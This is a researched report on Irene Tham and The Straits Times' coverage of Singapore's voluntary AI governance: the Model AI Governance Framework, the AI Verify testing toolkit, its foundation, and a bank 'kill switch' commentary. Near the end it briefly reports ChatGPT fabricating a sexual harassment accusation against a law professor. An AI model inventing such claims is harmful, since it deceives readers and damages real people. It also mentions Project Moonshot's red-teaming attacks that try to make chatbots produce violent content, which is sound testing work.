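# Irene Tham's reporting on Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and AI Verify

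## Who is Irene Tham, and which reports on Singapore's AI governance are hers?

Irene Tham is the technology editor of The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language newspaper. She has covered technology since 1999, and her subjects at the paper have included data privacy, cyber security and artificial intelligence. During her time there, the Singapore government introduced several voluntary AI governance initiatives for companies. The Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework), from 2019, offers guidance to companies that deploy AI. AI Verify, from 2022, is a toolkit companies use to test their own AI systems. The AI Verify Foundation, from 2023, has companies as members and develops the toolkit as open-source software.

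The Straits Times reported on these initiatives, but Tham's colleagues have the bylines on the AI governance stories listed below. Her prize-winning pieces are about government computers and bank security.

### Career

Tham began at CNET, a technology news publisher, where she reported on developments in Asia, according to her speaker biography from TechLaw.Fest, a conference on law and technology. The Global Inclusive Growth Summit's speaker biography, *Irene Tham*, adds that she spent a few years in Singapore with Fairfax Business Media, an Australian publisher, writing about technology management and business. She joined The Straits Times as a technology reporter in 2007. She was later promoted to oversee the paper's technology coverage, though neither biography gives the date, and she writes regular columns on how technology is shaping the world. Speakers often supply their own biographies,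 so these sources are more useful for dates and job titles than for judging her work.

Both biographies single out a story of 8 June 2016, "Public servants' computers to have no Net access", which reported that the government would cut public servants' work computers off from the internet. Singapore Press Holdings, then the paper's publisher, named it Story of the Year across its English, Malay and Tamil titles. Women's Forum's *Irene Tham*, which gives her title as Tech Editor, mentions other front-page exclusives, including one about the choice of a company to bring a unified e-payment system to 12,000 stalls in hawker centres (Singapore's cooked-food markets), canteens and coffee shops, and one about a trial of street lamps fitted with sensors.

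### The kill-switch commentary

*What does a bank’s ‘kill switch’ kill?* (Tham, 2024), a commentary of 16 December 2024, shows most clearly how Tham builds an argument. It starts with one customer's loss. In October of that year, he called his bank to freeze all his cards and savings. A day later, money from his account at POSB, a Singapore retail bank, could still top up his e-wallet at Wise, a money-transfer service. A total of $3,000 (in Singapore dollars, as are all the sums here) then went from the e-wallet to an unknown account overseas. A criminal with stolen login credentials had taken control of his e-SIM, the digital equivalent of a phone's SIM card, and so received the one-time passwords that banks send by phone.

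Tham then discusses what the freeze should have done. All retail banks in Singapore have introduced a mandatory "kill switch" since October 2022, in response to phishing attacks that cost about 790 OCBC Bank customers $13.7 million. The banks differ on whether the switch stops transfers through Giro, a direct-debit scheme dating from 1984 that people use to pay bills and receive salaries. It stops them at OCBC, Citibank and HSBC, but not at DBS, POSB, UOB, Standard Chartered or Maybank.

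A bank that stops Giro also interrupts salaries, tax payments, school fees and insurance premiums. But if the bank leaves Giro running, whoever controls a linked e-wallet can keep drawing on the customer's account, because the customer authorises the link only once, when setting it up, and later transfers need no approval. Tham adds that not all banks explain on their websites which services the switch affects.

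The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the banks, told the paper that it expects them to disclose what the kill switch disables and to let customers disable anything it doesn't cover. Tham wants more than disclosure, since most customers would not know to ask about Giro. She writes that MAS could require every kill switch to cover Giro, which she concedes would be inconvenient, or stop people from using Giro to top up e-wallets. She clearly leans towards the second remedy, because bank cards and PayNow, a local transfer service, can do the same job and are already covered by every bank's kill switch. The sums at stake had also grown, since a 2023 change in the law raised the limit on what an e-wallet may hold from $5,000 to $20,000, and the limit on what may pass through it in a year from $30,000 to $100,000.

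The argument rests mainly on the comparison between banks, which a reader could check bank by bank. The single case is weaker support. The customer is anonymous, and the paper understood that he had signed a non-disclosure agreement with POSB and his phone company. Tham says it is unclear whether POSB had told him Giro would stay on, or whether he had asked for that. Other things had also gone wrong before the kill switch became relevant. He had used the same login details for several accounts, and the authorities were investigating StarHub, his telecoms company, over its failure to verify who was asking to move e-SIMs to another phone. A common definition of the kill switch might have limited his loss, but it would not have kept the hacker out.

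The commentary won Tham the first IBM-Singapore Press Club award for technology journalism on 16 July 2025. Daniel Lai (2025), in *Straits Times Journalists Win Four Singapore Press Club Awards*, traced the piece to her discovery that Singapore had no uniform definition of a kill switch. Tham, then 51, told the paper that people wrongly imagine technology reporters "play with cool gadgets". She said the job combines several disciplines and involves putting the promises and perils of new developments in context for everyone. The kill-switch piece fits that description fairly well because it explains an obscure feature of a forty-year-old payment scheme through one man's experience.

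It is unclear whether the commentary changed policy. MAS and the banks later moved to tighten Giro safeguards, but The Straits Times' *MAS banks to tighten GIRO safeguards after double charging incidents* links the move to customers being charged twice. The commentary also gives no indication of what Tham thinks about AI governance. She was asking a regulator to sharpen a requirement that already bound the banks, and someone could hold that view whether or not they thought voluntary guidance was right for AI.

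### The agencies and the dates

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the two agencies behind the AI initiatives, issued the Model Framework together. IMDA regulates and promotes Singapore's digital and media industries. Tham's commentary shows it acting as a regulator, investigating StarHub. Its promotional role is more visible in IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018), which presents discussion of AI ethics partly as a way to support Singapore as a hub for AI development. The PDPC administers the country's data protection law.

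The two agencies' AI guidance and testing are voluntary, and a company may ignore them without legal penalty. The law firm WongPartnership's *Introduction of a Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* calls the Model Framework "voluntary" and notes that it is not tied to any one algorithm, technology or sector. In *How to address the AI Governance discussion?*, Remolina and Seah (2019) observed that national AI frameworks of the time were neither rules nor regulations, but expected this to change.

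They also give a reason for companies to adopt the Model Framework. It helps a company demonstrate that it handles data accountably, though the company must still follow existing law. Their account is sympathetic, and they write from close to the subject. The paper is the text of a speech for the head of a research centre at Singapore Management University, and IMDA helped fund the centre.

Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal practice guide, still lists Singapore's AI guidelines and testing frameworks as voluntary. They cover predictive AI, generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) and AI agents (which carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal with limited human direction). Binding statutes deal with particular harms, such as using generative AI to make child abuse material.

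The main dates are these:

- 5 June 2018: IMDA announces the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data, a body that Remolina and Seah call industry-led. On the same day IMDA and PDPC publish a paper on which, as WongPartnership notes, the Model Framework later builds.
- 23 January 2019: Singapore releases the Model Framework at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. IMDA's *Singapore releases Asia's first model AI governance framework* (2019) invites public comment and asks companies to try it out.
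- 21 January 2020: the second edition follows, on the date given in *Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes*, an article that describes Singapore's approach to evaluating AI as non-statutory.
- 25 May 2022: Josephine Teo, the communications minister, announces AI Verify in Davos, according to *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*. The official release, Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), describes the toolkit as a "Minimum Viable Product", meaning an early version with only the basic functions.
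- 7 June 2023: Teo announces the AI Verify Foundation at a technology conference in Singapore.

These were all official announcements. A newspaper does not need an exclusive, or its most experienced technology writer, to cover a minister's speech and a press release, which may be partly why so many different names appear on the AI stories.

### Who wrote what

Osmond Chia (2023) reported the launch of the Foundation in *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA*. Goh Yan Han (2024) covered the government's January 2024 proposal of a further framework for generative AI in *S'pore proposes new governance framework for generative AI*, drawing on an interview with Teo in Davos. Zhaki Abdullah (2024) covered Project Moonshot, a toolkit for developers who build applications on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in *Singapore rolls out toolkit to test generative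 AI safety*.

Other reporters have continued the coverage. Sarah Koh (2026), in *The different AI systems that have emerged over the last seven decades*, explained kinds of AI, from spam filters to AI agents, to general readers. In September 2026, Lee Li Ying wrote two reports on possible directions for policy. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) described Teo's view that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. A week later, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) covered a forum appearance by Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry.

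The Straits Times ran *New council to look into issues over AI use* (2018) on page A07 the day after IMDA announced the Advisory Council. The copy on Singapore Management University's website does not credit a reporter.

| Date | Headline | Reporter | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | New council to look into issues over AI use | No name on the university's copy | The Advisory Council |
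| 8 June 2023 | Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA | Osmond Chia | Launch of the AI Verify Foundation |
| 17 January 2024 | S'pore proposes new governance framework for generative AI | Goh Yan Han | Proposed framework for generative AI |
| 1 June 2024 | Singapore rolls out toolkit to test generative AI safety | Zhaki Abdullah | Project Moonshot |
| 16 December 2024 | What does a bank's 'kill switch' kill? | Irene Tham | Commentary on bank security |
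| 18 May 2026 | The different AI systems that have emerged over the last seven decades | Sarah Koh | Explainer on kinds of AI |
| 17 September 2026 | AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust | Lee Li Ying | Teo on AI safety rules |
| 24 September 2026 | Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting | Lee Li Ying | Tan on international cooperation |

Tham's one entry in the table is not about AI, but she may still have reported on the subject, since TechLaw.Fest lists AI among the topics she covered for the paper. It is unclear who wrote the paper's stories on the launches of January 2019, January 2020 and May 2022. Tham was on the staff throughout and could have written any of them, but that is no reason to credit her with one.

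Reprints only sometimes help to settle who wrote a report. Singapore Law Watch, a legal news site, put Tham's name on its copy of the kill-switch commentary. The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran the same text as *What does a bank’s ‘kill switch’ kill?* (2024) but credited only The Straits Times and a news agency, so a missing name on a reprint is not evidence of who wrote the original. Reprints can also change headlines and dates. Asia News Network's *Artificial Intelligence*, a listing of republished stories, gives Abdullah's Project Moonshot report a longer headline and dates it 5 June 2024, four days after the print edition.

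Her position as editor connects her with the AI coverage more loosely. Tham oversees technology coverage, according to the Global Inclusive Growth Summit, and both of Lee's reports appeared in the paper's Tech section. This does not show that she commissioned or edited either report, or agreed with the minister in it. Her connection to Goh's report is weaker still, because an interview with a minister at Davos could easily have gone through another desk.

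## What did the Model Framework ask of companies, and how was it reported?

The Model Framework grew out of the June 2018 discussion paper, which dealt with AI and personal data. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reported that companies could adapt the paper for their own internal rules and that the new Advisory Council would use it to start debate. OpenGov Asia, a news site about government technology, reported that PDPC had prepared the paper with other government bodies and industry, and that Singapore's central bank was an early collaborator. Digital Watch's *Singapore launches AI governance and ethics initiatives* noted that the paper was already built around two principles.

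S. Iswaran, then minister for communications and information, announced the council. GovInsider's *Singapore sets up AI ethics council* quoted him as saying it would help the government issue guidelines and codes of practice "for voluntary adoption by businesses". So the government had chosen a voluntary approach before the council had any members besides its chairman, former attorney-general V.K. Rajah.

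IMDA (2018) announced the full council of eleven on 30 August. IMDA's *Council Members of the Advisory Council on the Ethical use of AI* lists eight members who worked for companies: Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, DBS (Singapore's largest bank), the state investor Temasek, the venture capital firm Jungle Ventures, Social Credits and Parrot Social. The Google and Alibaba members were in-house lawyers, and Microsoft's was a technology officer. The other three members were Rajah; Chan Heng Chee, who chaired a university research centre on cities; and Peter Ho, who chaired the steering committee of the National Supercomputing Centre.

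IMDA said the members included "advocates of social and consumer interests". Nobody on the list has a post at a consumer group or charity, though a job title doesn't show every interest a person advocates for. The council was also supposed to consult consumer representatives, investors and companies' own ethics boards.

The Advisory Council first met on 30 November 2018, when members discussed the June paper and suggested improvements to the draft framework, according to IMDA's *Inaugural meeting of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use*. The first edition came out less than eight weeks later, which left little time to do more than comment on the draft.

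### Two principles and four areas

The first edition of PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* starts from two principles. A company that uses AI to make decisions should ensure that the process is explainable, transparent and fair. Its AI systems should also be "human-centric", meaning that people's interests, including their safety and well-being, come first in design and use. PDPC concedes that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness "are impossible to attain", but asks companies to strive for them.

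PDPC wrote the guidance for companies that deploy AI at scale, not for those whose office software has merely added an AI feature. The guidance did not cover legal liability, intellectual property or the effects of AI on jobs. PDPC advised companies to consider a solution without AI if using AI ethically would cost more than the expected benefits.

The guidance covers four areas, starting with internal governance. A company should decide who is responsible for each stage of an AI system, train those people and get the support of its board. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), gives Mastercard as an example. The payments company scores each proposed AI project for risk and sends the high-risk ones to a council that includes its chief data, privacy and information security officers. Low-risk projects go ahead without that review.

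Operations management is the most technical area. A company should know where its data came from, test its models on data they weren't trained on, and check whether its datasets leave anyone out. A dataset of only Asian faces, for example, is a poor basis for facial recognition in a mixed population. The company should also be able to explain how its system reaches a prediction, though PDPC doubts that technical detail helps most people. Someone refused a loan may learn more from hearing that they would have got it if their average debt had been 15% lower. If explaining the system isn't practical, the company can document that it produces the same result in the same situation, though PDPC says this isn't equivalent to an explanation.

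Under the Model Framework, a company should tell customers whether it uses AI and communicate with them in plain language. It can also tell people how a decision may affect them and whether they can get it reversed. The framework provides a separate method for the remaining area, human involvement in decisions.

### How much should a person be involved?

PDPC sets out roughly these steps:

1. The company decides what it wants from AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and weighs that against the risks.
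2. It works out what harm a wrong decision could do, which will differ between a hospital and a clothes shop.
3. It rates the probability and the severity of that harm, each as high or low. This puts the decision in one of four boxes.
4. It chooses a level of human involvement. A person may approve every decision ("human-in-the-loop"), supervise and step in when needed ("human-over-the-loop"), or have no part in it and no power to override the system ("human-out-of-the-loop").
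5. It records its reasoning and reviews the choice regularly.

PDPC doesn't assign a level of involvement to each box, so the company makes that judgement itself.

The worked example is an online retailer that wants to automate its food recommendations using customers' browsing and purchase histories. The harm is a recommendation that doesn't meet the customer's perceived needs. Its severity is low because customers still decide what to buy. Its probability could be high or low, depending on how well the system works, but the severity is low enough that the retailer can leave people out of the loop either way.

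The first edition adds that if the system keeps promoting sugary drinks to certain customers while public concern about diabetes is growing, the retailer should consider adjusting the model to promote them less. This shows how much the result depends on the definition of harm in step 2. An unwanted suggestion is trivial, but a steady push towards an unhealthy diet may not be, and the retailer would have reached a different answer if it had defined harm that way from the start. PDPC dropped the sugary drinks from the second edition and kept only a general reminder to review the rating as social norms change.

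Medical diagnosis is at the other end of the scale. A doctor may use AI to find possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition, but a wrong choice could do severe harm, so the doctor makes the final decision. The system must also show which factors it used and how it weighted them, or the doctor's approval would mean little.

Remolina and Seah took this further than either edition does, writing that life-and-death situations should always require a human to make the final call. For safety-critical systems, PDPC asked companies to let a person take control, or to make sure the system can shut down safely where control isn't possible. In the second edition, PDPC added other factors that a company may consider, including whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. It gave driverless vehicles, which make life-and-death decisions, as a case where having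 a person approve each decision would be impractical.

A company can also choose different levels of human involvement for different parts of one system. Suade Labs, which sells software that helps banks comply with regulations, keeps a person in the loop when its AI suggests how to comply, since a mistake could be expensive for the customer. It uses human supervision for tuning the model, because customers differ on whether they would rather have false alarms or missed cases.

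### The objections of June 2019 and the second edition

PDPC accepted public feedback on the first edition until 30 June 2019, according to Conventus Law (2019), a legal news site. The Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019) came four days before the deadline. The group included academics, data scientists, AI researchers and members of two non-profit organisations, DataKind SG and Effective Altruism SG. It agreed that companies needed baseline guidance, but thought this version was too narrow and too thin.

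The group's complaint about scope has held up. It pointed out that the section on human involvement was written as if AI systems make decisions, and much of the section on operations as if they learn from data. The first might not suit a system that generates content, and the second wouldn't suit an expert system, which follows rules written by people. PDPC stated, possibly in response, that the guidance applied mainly to machine learning. Iswaran's foreword to the second edition mentions GPT-2, an early text generator, but the section on human involvement still dealt with decisions. The government proposed separate guidance for generative AI four years later.

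The working group also wanted a full discussion of possible harms, including demeaning or discriminatory portrayals of people. The second edition has no such section, and its short passage on discrimination is unchanged. The group asked for longer explanations of the principles, partly so that PDPC could monitor companies by collecting samples of their data and decisions. PDPC left the principles almost unchanged and did not adopt the monitoring proposal. It also clarified that a company needs an audit of its algorithms only when a regulator requests one and there is no other way to find out how they actually work.

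The group noted that the first edition's acknowledgements listed only companies and trade bodies, though Iswaran's foreword to that edition mentioned academics among those consulted. The group suggested consulting academics and civil society, perhaps through citizens' juries. In his foreword to the second edition, Iswaran credited the experience of organisations using AI and feedback from international forums, such as expert groups at the European Commission and the OECD. The group had also wanted PDPC to state that companies have a social responsibility beyond winning consumers' confidence. The second edition still aimed to build confidence, though it widened "consumer confidence" to "stakeholder confidence".

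The group's hardest point for a voluntary scheme to answer was that careful governance takes time and money, so a company that expects its rivals to skip it has a reason to skip it too. The group proposed meetings where companies could show each other that they intended to follow the guidance. PDPC's list of changes doesn't address this.

PDPC also added company examples to each section, explained human supervision more fully, and told companies to focus on the features that matter most to the people affected. It added measures for robustness (how well a system handles unexpected inputs), reproducibility and auditability, and expanded the section on customers to cover other stakeholders.

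PDPC also softened its wording in 2020, which the list of changes doesn't mention. In 2019 it wrote that companies "should" have internal governance structures and "should" keep identifying and reviewing risks. In 2020 it wrote that they "may wish to consider" various features of such structures, and that continual review was "desirable". It had also written that companies "should ensure" that a person could take control of a safety-critical system, but now called this "prudent". The softer wording didn't change anyone's legal duties, but it made it easier for a company to say that it was following the guidance.

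### The guide, the use cases and the adopters

Two companion documents came out with the second edition. One of them, the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations, helps companies compare their practices with the Model Framework. IMDA developed it with the World Economic Forum, and more than 60 organisations contributed, including Google, Microsoft, DBS and Mastercard, according to IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020).

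The plan had sounded stricter a year earlier. IMDA (2019) had said that the two bodies would develop a "measurement matrix" for regulators and certification bodies to assess companies with. With the guide, companies assessed themselves. Iswaran (2020) said in *Remarks by Minister S Iswaran at the Joint Press Conference* that the guide would pave the way for assessment by professionals in the field. Software for testing AI systems came only with AI Verify in 2022.

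PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* describes how particular organisations applied the guidance. Its second volume includes AI Singapore, a national programme that had started over 50 projects with companies and used the Model Framework in developing AI for them. These accounts are useful illustrations, but they are success stories and can't show how many companies tried the guidance and gave up.

The number of adopters comes from the government, whose accounts varied slightly. The headline of IMDA's release refers to "fifteen global companies" taking up the Model Framework, while a footnote refers to "over fifteen organisations" and lists eight: DBS, HSBC, Mastercard, Visa, Suade Labs, pymetrics, UCARE.AI and Ngee Ann Polytechnic, which is a school. Iswaran said that 15 organisations had "taken up or aligned themselves to" it. A company whose practices already matched the guidance could count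 as aligned without changing anything. Four of the eight, DBS, Mastercard, Visa and Suade Labs, also contributed to the self-assessment guide, and the chief executive of DBS sat on the Advisory Council.

### The news reports

No known story about the 2018, 2019 or 2020 announcements carries Tham's byline. The only surviving parts of The Straits Times' coverage are a 2018 headline and some quotations from a 2020 interview.

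Singapore Management University's copy of the 2018 Straits Times story has only the headline, "New council to look into issues over AI use". The Business Times (2018), a sister paper, covered the same event under a headline about trust and ethics being crucial for companies advancing AI. It reported a $4.5 million grant for a five-year research programme at the university. The first headline focuses on the council and the second on what companies need, but headlines are weak evidence of how the two papers treated the story.

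The fullest newspaper account of the January 2019 launch is also from The Business Times. The Economic Development Board (EDB), the government agency that attracts foreign investment, republished it as *Singapore releases model governance framework on AI*. The lead says that companies in Singapore and elsewhere "can adopt" the framework, so readers learned that it was optional. They learned less about what adopting it would involve, because the report gives the two principles but not the four areas or the method for rating harm. It mentions the online shop only as an example of what AI can do.

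Much of the Business Times report matches IMDA's *Transcript of Interview with Minister S Iswaran at the World Economic Forum* (2019). The toughest question in either is whether the framework would put companies off Singapore. Nobody in the transcript asks what would happen if a company ignored the framework. Iswaran said that working with industry would help the government understand "what could eventually become a set of rules and regulations". The Business Times left that out, although it was probably the most newsworthy thing he said, because it suggested that the voluntary approach might not last.

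His view that AI was "too new and too nascent" for firm rules appears almost word for word in Remolina and Seah, so their paper is of little use as independent support for it.

The Straits Times interviewed Iswaran around the launch of the second edition in January 2020. Out-Law's *Singapore updates AI use guidance in digital Davos push*, a report on a law firm's news site, is the source for the interview and doesn't name the reporter. The passages it quotes are about Singapore's place in the digital economy, not about what companies should do. Out-Law may have picked those passages to suit its own story, so they don't show what the whole interview was like.

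Most of the other statements come from official releases:

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Rajah | Businesses should try the framework and report back | Release, IMDA; paraphrased in The Business Times |
| January 2019 | Murat Sonmez, World Economic Forum | Singapore is "focused on innovation and technology" and a welcome partner | Release, IMDA; paraphrased in The Business Times |
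| January 2019 | Iswaran | Industry "has already helped shape this" | Official transcript, IMDA |
| January 2020 | Rajah | Singapore "took a huge step today" towards trusted AI | Release, IMDA |
| January 2020 | Kay Firth-Butterfield, World Economic Forum | The framework is "an essential tool" for companies' governance work | Release, IMDA |
| January 2020 | Iswaran | "We are a small, open economy" that depends on connectivity, innovation and trade | Straits Times interview, quoted by Out-Law |

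All four speakers were involved in the project. Microsoft and Suade Labs joined Iswaran's panel at Davos in 2020, but the official release quotes neither. Out-Law found someone outside the project, Bryan Tan, a technology lawyer at the firm's Singapore partner. He supported the framework and described a first wave of organisations "adopting elements" of it, a more modest claim than the government's headline.

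## What does AI Verify test, and how were its pilot and foundation reported?

Companies that said they followed the Model Framework didn't have to show evidence, but AI Verify lets them produce some. IMDA and PDPC developed the toolkit, but companies do the testing themselves, as they did in the pilot that began in May 2022. They run the software on their own computers, so their models and data stay in-house.

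AI Verify collects two kinds of evidence. In technical tests, the software measures properties of a model and its data, such as fairness between groups. In process checks, the company uses documents to answer questions about how it built and oversees the system.

### What goes in and what the toolkit covers

For the technical tests, the company supplies a trained model and test data with known outcomes. The pilot version accepted only models of up to about two gigabytes, according to MDDI's *Background on Singapore's AI Governance Work*, an annex to the launch release. The toolkit could handle common models that sort cases into two categories or predict a number, mostly from tables of data. It had limited support for images and none for models that learn without labelled examples.

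The toolkit runs existing open-source software on the model. *AI Verify*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the components, including SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, and Fairlearn, which measures fairness. IMDA packaged these tools and added user guidance and the process checks.

The agencies counted 11 principles on which countries broadly agree and chose eight for the pilot. They left out security and data governance, where other certification schemes already existed, and a broad principle about benefits to society and the planet. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency* sets out the evidence for each of the eight:

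| Principle | Technical test | Documents for the process checks |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | None | What the company tells people about the system's use, limits and risks |
| Explainability | Which factors contribute to the model's output | Reasons for choosing this kind of model |
| Repeatability | None | Where the model and its data came from |
| Safety | None | Risk assessments, and the remaining risks the company accepts |
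| Robustness | Whether the model copes with unexpected input | A review of what could harm performance, including attacks |
| Fairness | Whether results are biased between groups the company specifies | How the company chose its measure of fairness |
| Accountability | None | How management oversees the system |
| Human agency and oversight | None | How people can take control of the system |

So AI Verify assessed five of the eight principles through documents alone. By June 2023, process checks covered all 11 principles, but technical tests still covered only three.

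### What a report looks like

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a 71-page sample report for an invented company whose model predicts whether loan applicants will default. Its summary page shows that all three technical tests ran successfully, which means only that the software finished running them. The model was right 50% of the time, no better than tossing a coin, and its accuracy fell to 26% when the toolkit altered the test data to test its robustness. The report describes that drop as large and suggests ways to make the model more robust, but it doesn't give the model a failing result.

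The explainability test ranks the eight inputs that most affect the model's predictions, and gender and race are among them. The report suggests that the company consider sharing these factors with its stakeholders, or grouping them into vaguer categories if disclosure would reveal confidential information.

Of the 85 process checks, the invented company answered "Yes" to 32, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. A "Yes" means the company has documents showing it carried out the step. For each principle, the report lists what the company hasn't done and explains the risk.

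### A fairness test with invented numbers

The sample company measured fairness partly by the false discovery rate, which here is the share of the model's predictions of default that turn out to be wrong. Suppose a bank tests such a model on 200 past borrowers, and would have refused anyone the model expected to default. All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
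| Borrowers | 100 | 100 |
| Actually repaid | 60 | 80 |
| Model predicted default | 30 | 10 |
| Predicted to default, but repaid | 6 | 4 |
| False discovery rate | 6 ÷ 30 = 20% | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| Share of good borrowers wrongly refused | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |

The false discovery rate is 20 percentage points higher for women, when the gap should ideally be close to zero. A refusal is twice as likely to be a mistake if the applicant is a woman.

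The last row shows the opposite, because a man who would have repaid is twice as likely to be refused as a woman who would have repaid. The bank could narrow the first gap by refusing fewer of the women it has doubts about, but then even fewer creditworthy women would be refused and the second gap would grow, so someone has to decide which mistake matters more. The numbers are also so small that the first gap would disappear if two of the four women refused by mistake had defaulted.

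The toolkit can calculate these rates and help the bank choose between measures, but the bank has to decide what gap is tolerable. The sample report makes no recommendation for further action if the company considers a gap "negligible and acceptable".

### No pass mark

AI Verify has no pass mark. PDPC's *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021), a design paper from the year before the launch, explains that acceptable thresholds "often do not exist" because the technology is new and changing. That's a fair reason not to invent a number, but without one, two banks could find the same gap, reach opposite conclusions and both publish genuine AI Verify reports. IMDA hoped to develop benchmarks for particular industries as more companies ran the tests.

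At the launch, the Ministry of Communications and Information said the toolkit did not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system would be safe or free from bias. Self-testing is a further weakness because the company chooses the test data, the groups to compare and the measure. A lender could report a tiny gap between men and women without checking for differences by age. The ministry also called the process "objective and verifiable", which describes the calculations better than the company's choices about what to test.

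### The pilot's participants and the 2022 coverage

The ministry named ten participants that had tested the toolkit or given feedback before the launch: AWS, DBS, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Singapore Airlines, Standard Chartered, UCARE.AI, X0PA.AI and, jointly, the technology firm NCS and the Land Transport Authority. IMDA's *Quotes from Industry and Partners* gives their statements. NCS had tried an early version on a transport project in April 2022 and thought such a framework would build trust among its clients. The transport authority was just starting to explore AI and wanted clear guidelines. Singapore Airlines said it had gained insights that improved its digital capabilities, and X0PA.AI wanted to learn from other companies' practices.

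These are plausible reasons for joining, but none of the statements includes a test result. One example of a company finding and fixing a flaw would have been better evidence that the toolkit worked. Officials later said that the pilot had "attracted the interest" of more than 50 companies, including IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS, but this does not mean that all of them tested their systems.

The Straits Times' report on the pilot is available as a Singapore Economic Development Board reprint, *Collaborative, incremental approach is Singapore's way to regulate digital domain* (2022), which doesn't name Tham or any other reporter. The report opens with Singapore working with technology companies on regulations that the country can enforce, and the toolkit comes third. It describes use of the toolkit as voluntary, with companies assessing themselves.

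The newspaper's report didn't explain the toolkit's limits. It said firms could use the toolkit to demonstrate that their systems are safe and do not discriminate, a stronger claim than the ministry had made. Apart from Teo, the only person quoted was Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who praised Singapore for releasing an early product and learning from feedback. The report didn't mention that Microsoft was one of the ten participants.

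### The Foundation

IMDA released the toolkit as open-source software when Teo announced the Foundation in June 2023, so anyone could download, change or add to the code. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) also invited audit firms to build the toolkit into their services, which would let someone outside the company do the testing.

The Foundation is a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA. Seven "premier" members set its strategy and decide how the toolkit develops: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company backed by Temasek. The general members included Adobe, DBS, Meta, SenseTime and Singapore Airlines, but copies of the announcement differ on how many there were. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* gives "more than 50", while TechNode Global reported more than 60.

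### Chia's report, the speech and the release

Chia opened his report by saying that "movers and shakers" in AI had allied with the authorities to tackle problems such as bias, copyright and AI's "susceptibility to lying". He wrote that the foundation had at least 60 members, including IMDA, Google, Microsoft, DBS, Meta and Adobe.

His account of the toolkit is brief and slightly imprecise. He wrote that it analyses datasets and AI code, though the technical tests mainly measure how a finished model performs on test data. He also described the principles as "laid out by the foundation", but IMDA and PDPC had chosen them before the Foundation existed. He reported that the toolkit was now available to all companies, but did not mention that it was open source or that companies could run the tests themselves, with no pass mark.

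Chia spent much of the article on the risks of generative AI and reported that the Foundation had "set its sights" on the technology. The most important omission was a limit stated in the Foundation's own primer, that the toolkit "cannot test generative AI/LLMs". The official fact sheet was less direct, but it limited the technical tests to classification and regression models. Readers of the newspaper could easily have concluded that the new alliance already had a tool for checking chatbots.

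Chia made those risks much more concrete than the official release, which only listed six of them. Drawing on a discussion paper by IMDA and Aicadium, he described how ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal and accused a law professor. He also reported that image generators tended to show a light-skinned person when asked for an "American person".

Chia quoted three people. Most of Teo's remarks closely follow the official text of her speech, *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence* (Teo, 2023), including her line that a desire for AI safety need not mean "pulling the drawbridge to innovation". But he left out her warning that effective safeguards "will take time and good research to discover", which would have tempered the lead.

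The other two spoke at the conference, and the release quotes neither of them. Elham Tabassi, of the US standards agency NIST, said there was an immediate need for guidance on how to verify AI models. Kathy Baxter of Salesforce said the Foundation would bring more people into the discussion, instead of "picking the same handful of individuals" to make the decisions. Chia didn't mention that Salesforce was one of the seven members that would set the Foundation's direction, which would have changed how Baxter's quotation read. Nobody in the article describes using the toolkit or criticises it.

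### Catching up with generative AI

In June 2023, the toolkit couldn't test the kind of AI that people were most worried about. IMDA and the Foundation first responded in October 2023 by publishing a draft catalogue of ways to evaluate large language models. *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)* (Lai, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes the catalogue's proposed baseline, which covers robustness, factual accuracy, bias, toxic output and data governance. Model developers joined a testing programme launched with the catalogue, and Anthropic gave IMDA access to some of its models.

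Project Moonshot, a software tool, followed on 31 May 2024. Abdullah reported that developers connect it to their application and choose from established tests. Some are benchmarks that check, for example, whether the application understands local languages. Others are attacks that try to make it misbehave, for instance by producing violent content. The Government Technology Agency contributed a tool for recognising vulgar Singlish, the local form of English. The Foundation had 120 members by then, about twice as many as at its launch.

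Project Moonshot is a separate tool and doesn't extend the original fairness test to chatbots. That test requires a known right answer for each case, such as whether a borrower repaid, but much of what a chatbot writes has no single right answer. In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence*, delivered at the launch, Teo conceded that AI Verify was "by no means a perfect tool".

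The process checks took another year to cover generative AI. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* dates the extension to 29 May 2025, and the current version has 106 checks across the 11 principles. One check is whether the company consulted users at the earliest stages of development, with correspondence as the evidence.

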